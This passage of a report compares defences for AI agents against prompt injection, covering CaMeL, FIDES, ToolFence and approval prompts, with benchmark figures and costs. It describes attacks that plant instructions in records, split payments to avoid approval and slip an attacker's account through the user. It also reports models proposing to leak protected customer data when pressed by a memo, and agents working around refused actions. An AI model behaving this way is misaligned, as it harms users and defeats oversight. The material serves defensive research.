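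Long tasks give an attacker more of these openings. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested their own design and several others on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over several records the agent reads. With Qwen3-max, 76.3% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with ToolFence. Neither defence let any attack through on AgentDojo. They explain that false options in the records can make a harmful step look like a normal part of the work.

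Some calls are harmful only in combination. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an attack that splits one payment into several small ones, none of which needs approval. The attack always succeeded when the policy didn't limit the total and never when it did. Checks on where a value came from can also fail if the attacker gets the user to supply it. In one test of ToolFence, all five wrongly permitted calls came from a task in which the user's request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

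### Confidential data in an argument the tool accepts

Permission to read data and permission to call a tool do not settle whether that data may go into that call. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, published a study of this gap in August. Suppose a value $d$ from source $s$ is in the context, and the model writes it into field $f$ of a call with purpose $p$ and destination $r$. The call is a violation if

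$$d \text{ appears in } f \quad\text{and}\quad \text{not } \mathrm{allow}(s,d,p,r,f)$$

For example, a customer's occupation may help to route a support request, while company policy forbids sending it to a marketing service.

In the test, an agent had to draft the details of a product offer for a launch review. Its context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which it was not allowed to pass on. In most sessions, a memo claimed that the review needed this information. Dong and colleagues combined six levels of pressure, from no memo to an order from a supposed compliance lead, with four versions of the privacy rule. This gave 24 sessions for each of five models: the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

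| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Keep personal data to a minimum | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four fields without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| As above, and the ban outranks any memo | 8 of 30 |

The models disclosed data in 40 of the 90 sessions with a stated rule, exposing an average of 3.25 of the four fields in each of those 40 sessions. The overall disclosure rate ranged from 20.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Sonnet 4.6. With the strictest rule, the DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the Claude models disclosed data in 8 of 18 sessions. A company therefore cannot assume that wording effective for one model will work for another.

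Dong and colleagues captured every call locally and sent none, so the rates show what the models proposed, not what any service received. They ran each combination once per model, on a single task, and put the rule and the memo in the same prompt, so message roles could not help separate them. Haiku's low rate may also be misleading, because only 14 of its 24 responses contained arguments the software could read, and the rest were counted as sessions without a disclosure.

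A check on the function and the recipient would let these calls through. The reader sets in FIDES would stop them if the receiving service had no right to the data, but do not record a purpose. Monitoring what the model writes around the call would also be unreliable, since the DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions without mentioning an exception to the rule.

Dong and colleagues propose code that compares each argument with a list of protected values and their permitted purposes. In a small replay of prepared calls, the code blocked all 21 forbidden calls and ran all three permitted ones. It recognises only exact values and conversions registered in advance, so a paraphrase would get past it.

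### The price in completed tasks, tokens and time

For FIDES, the cost in lost work depends heavily on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks a GPT-4o agent completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Tasks whose plan depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
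| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The label checks alone stopped the ordinary agent from completing most banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of them by hiding untrusted text, but still completed only about half. Most travel tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the loss on travel tasks came mainly from GPT-4o mishandling the variables that hide the text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

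For CaMeL, three teams that were developing competing designs have published figures. Li, Cao and Xiao measured the first two rows of this table and Xu and colleagues the third:

| Model | Ordinary agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% |
| Average of 15 open models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% |

*AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar 29.97% for CaMeL. All three teams found a large loss, though as rivals they had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Some of the loss comes from weak models, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program. With one small model, Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL had no program to run in 68% of cases. Within the Gemma-4 family, this share fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest.

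CaMeL also takes longer and uses more computation. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, the average task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.31 without it. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the ordinary agent, partly because CaMeL has the model repair a faulty program up to ten times. A minute's delay matters little for a monthly report but would annoy an employee waiting for an answer.

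The gap in completed tasks between CaMeL and an undefended agent narrows during an attack, because attacks also divert the undefended agent from its work. With Llama 3.3 70B, the undefended agent's completion rate fell from 59.8% to 47.7% under attack. CaMeL's rate under attack was 39.3%, so the gap shrank from 22.7 percentage points to 8.4.

### When the plan depends on what a document says

Costa and colleagues give a precise account of which tasks suffer. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the company's data is $d$. The task is data independent if

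$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

where $D$ contains all the data the agent might find. In other words, at least one sequence works whatever the documents say. The buyer's comparison is of this kind, because the assistant always opens the quotes, looks up current prices and emails a summary. An isolated model can write that summary without affecting the sequence.

An agent told to do whatever a new supplier's onboarding letter requires has to read the letter before it can plan, because one letter may ask for a tax form and another for a call to the warehouse. This makes the task data dependent. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks also tell the agent to read a file and act on it. FIDES marks the context as untrusted as soon as the agent reads the file, then blocks the payment or the change of address. Costa and colleagues describe most of these task failures as intended, because the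 software cannot tell a genuine instruction in the file from a planted one.

Ordinary online services also rely on instructions from outsiders. Li, Cao and Xiao give the example of a website that emails a one-time code and asks the user to enter it on a confirmation page, where an agent that never acts on outside text could not log in. When the original rules do not cover a step like this, ToolFence has an isolated model review it, and the model can add a narrow permission. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence completed 64.3% of tasks, nearly as many as the undefended agent, and took 10.3 seconds per task. But the defence then depends on a model's judgement again, and Li, Cao and Xiao report that the reviewer may approve too much when an attacker spreads instructions over several records.

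CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent, but completed 28.1% of tasks, only slightly more than CaMeL. In 43% of its failures, the small model's advance plan left out a step the task needed. CapLite also has to ask about any recipient the user describes but does not name. If the buyer writes "my manager" instead of an address, the assistant must check with her before it sends the summary.

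Kolluri and colleagues object that comparisons of this kind are unfair to the strict designs. The ordinary agent in the comparison runs every call without asking, whereas real products usually ask a person before an action with consequences. They therefore counted the approvals that each agent would need on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, all the agents below completed similar numbers of tasks if a person approved whatever they asked for:

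| Agent | Completed without any approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent, asking only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, asking only when a label check fails | 50.1% | 18.8 |

Their improved system, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval. With a different model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark where the tasks are to post a comment or vote for a post, because the agent never had to read the untrusted text. This is good evidence that labels interfere little with the work when the plan doesn't depend on the documents. But with the onboarding letter, someone still has to approve either the text or the actions that follow from it.

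### Who writes and maintains the rules

CaMeL's benchmark results depend on security policies that its developers supplied for each of AgentDojo's four environments. A company would need its own policies and would have to revise them whenever it added a tool or changed a procedure. It would also need labels for its data. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them, for instance by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They note that this label is too strict if someone has shared the email more widely.

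Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, list three ways to write the rules for an agent's task: a person can specify them, a language model can infer them from the task description, or an administrator can provide templates for common jobs. Their system protects shared research computers, where an agent that obeys hostile text still has valid credentials and passes the usual access checks. In one of their tests, rules about files, network addresses, tools and data volumes detected 75% of the attacks. Detecting the rest required searching for known attack patterns, which has limits familiar from text filters.

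Having a model write the rules saves labour, but how well they work depends on the model. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0% when GPT-4o wrote its policies. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 15 open models, each writing its own policies, Progent reduced the rate from 16.66% to 4.85%. It also reduced completion of legitimate tasks from 59.4% to 43.8%, so the policies were too loose for some calls and too strict for others. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more often and their policies did not make up for it.

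CapLite derives its rules from the tools' names and descriptions instead of having a model write policies. It treats a tool whose name begins with "get" or "search" as read-only and one whose name begins with "send" or "pay" as making changes. It refuses any tool with an unfamiliar verb. A company would have to check that its tools' names are accurate, which is much less work than writing a policy for every task. But the rules would not cover the company's own procedures, such as who may approve a new supplier.

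Fixed rules also become outdated during a task. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed ToolFence's ability to add permissions, task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8% on another benchmark, while the attack success rate hardly changed. In a company, each of those lost tasks would lead to a complaint to whoever maintains the rules. None of these studies measured how many hours that maintenance takes.

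Lists of permitted commands need less upkeep, but they can let through a harmful use of an ordinary command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that starts a project's setup script and so runs whatever code the script contains. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security said that such lists have sometimes made attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already approved. The list of image domains in EchoLeak failed in a similar way, because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch any address.

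### What an approval is worth

If the rules do not settle a case, the software asks a person. Kolluri and colleagues assume that this person would stop every harmful call, so their finding that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo depends partly on that assumption. They acknowledge that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which users approve actions without thinking.

The available evidence suggests that users often approve permission requests without reading them carefully. In the survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to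 answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do. The survey was small and the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so neither study shows how often a typical employee approves a harmful call.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than trust. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. An agent whose action is refused often looks for another way to reach its goal. This helps if the new way avoids sensitive data, but it can defeat the purpose of the refusal if the user objected to the goal itself.

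*Approve What, Exactly?* counted an average of 0.75 approval requests per legitimate AgentDojo task for the strict designs, which tie each approval to a specific effect. At that rate, an employee who gives an assistant 20 such tasks a day would see about 15 requests. Asking less often may not help, because the software then allows more actions without the employee seeing them. In a simulation that assumed each request makes the user more likely to approve the next one, asking only about amounts and new payees let attackers succeed in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The exact figure depends on assumptions about the effect of fatigue, which nobody has measured.

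Improving permission requests is more promising than reducing their number. In *Options, Not Clicks*, users could limit a permission, for example to email addresses at their own company, and they chose a limited permission 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary dialogue. Sandboxes reduce interruptions because the agent can act freely inside the boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, but notes that a sandbox works only if it is configured correctly.

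### Adoption of the strict designs

Few companies use agents with this kind of protection. In a sponsored article published by SC Media in August 2026, a writer from Sophos claims that no mainstream orchestration layer has adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. Sophos has a reason to stress the gap, because it sells security products and the article recommends measures that companies can take without waiting for such designs.

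The claim is too broad when applied to the two-model pattern, because Microsoft had already released FIDES, which builds on that pattern, in Agent Framework in May. But the feature is experimental, and Agent Framework is not one of the five named products. Microsoft describes its work on labels in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as a prototype.

The claim may still be correct for CaMeL itself. In November, Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL from its developers' code, which is weak evidence that no maintained commercial version existed. Microsoft said in its May announcement that most agents in use rely on either a defensive system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions, which supports the article's wider point.

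Vendors have more readily adopted sandboxes, which need no labels and little knowledge of the task. According to the Sophos author, most orchestration layers include one, though it is often off by default. But a sandbox would not stop the purchasing assistant from sending contracts through an email tool it needs for its work.

### When bounded harm is worth the lost tasks

Supporters of strict designs reply that companies should assume an attacker will eventually control the model. The Sophos author compares this to the wider field of computer security, where companies stopped expecting to block all malware and began limiting how far it could spread. On this view, completion rate is the wrong main measure, because failing a task that an employee can finish by hand is less serious than leaking a contract that no one can recall.

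This argument depends on how much a leak would cost. Let $a$ be the chance that a task includes hostile text, $s$ the chance that the text then succeeds against an ordinary agent, and $L$ the loss. Let $\Delta u$ be the additional share of tasks that the strict design fails to complete, and $v$ the cost of doing one by hand. Ignoring maintenance and any attacks that still succeed, the strict design pays for itself if

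$$a\,s\,L > \Delta u\, v$$

For CaMeL with Qwen3-max, $\Delta u$ was 0.232. Suppose that finishing a task by hand costs $10, one task in a thousand includes hostile text, and 2% of those attacks succeed. The design is then worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than $116,000, or more than $11,600 if 20% succeed. All of these inputs except $\Delta u$ are invented, and a company will rarely know $a$. The case for a strict design is stronger than this calculation implies if a single loss could ruin the company.

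| Task | Does the plan depend on outside text? | Possible harm from a wrong call | Is a strict design worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices from registered suppliers | No | High | Yes |
| Compare quotes with confidential contracts | No | High | Yes, but the comparison can still be false |
| Follow a new supplier's onboarding letter | Yes | High | Only if a person sets the steps |
| Summarise public reports, with no private data or outside channel | No | Low | Rarely |

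The reply is most convincing for the first two tasks, where the company can set the order of calls in advance without losing much flexibility. It also applies to routine changes to user permissions, such as those in the ServiceNow case, because employees seldom need an assistant to improvise when making them.

It is least convincing for the onboarding letter. A strict design would either block most of the work or require approval for every step, and a tired employee might approve every one. The company could instead have the buyer read the letter and write her own request listing the steps she accepts. The assistant could then carry them out under the same checks as any other task, but she would have done the part of the job she wanted an assistant for.
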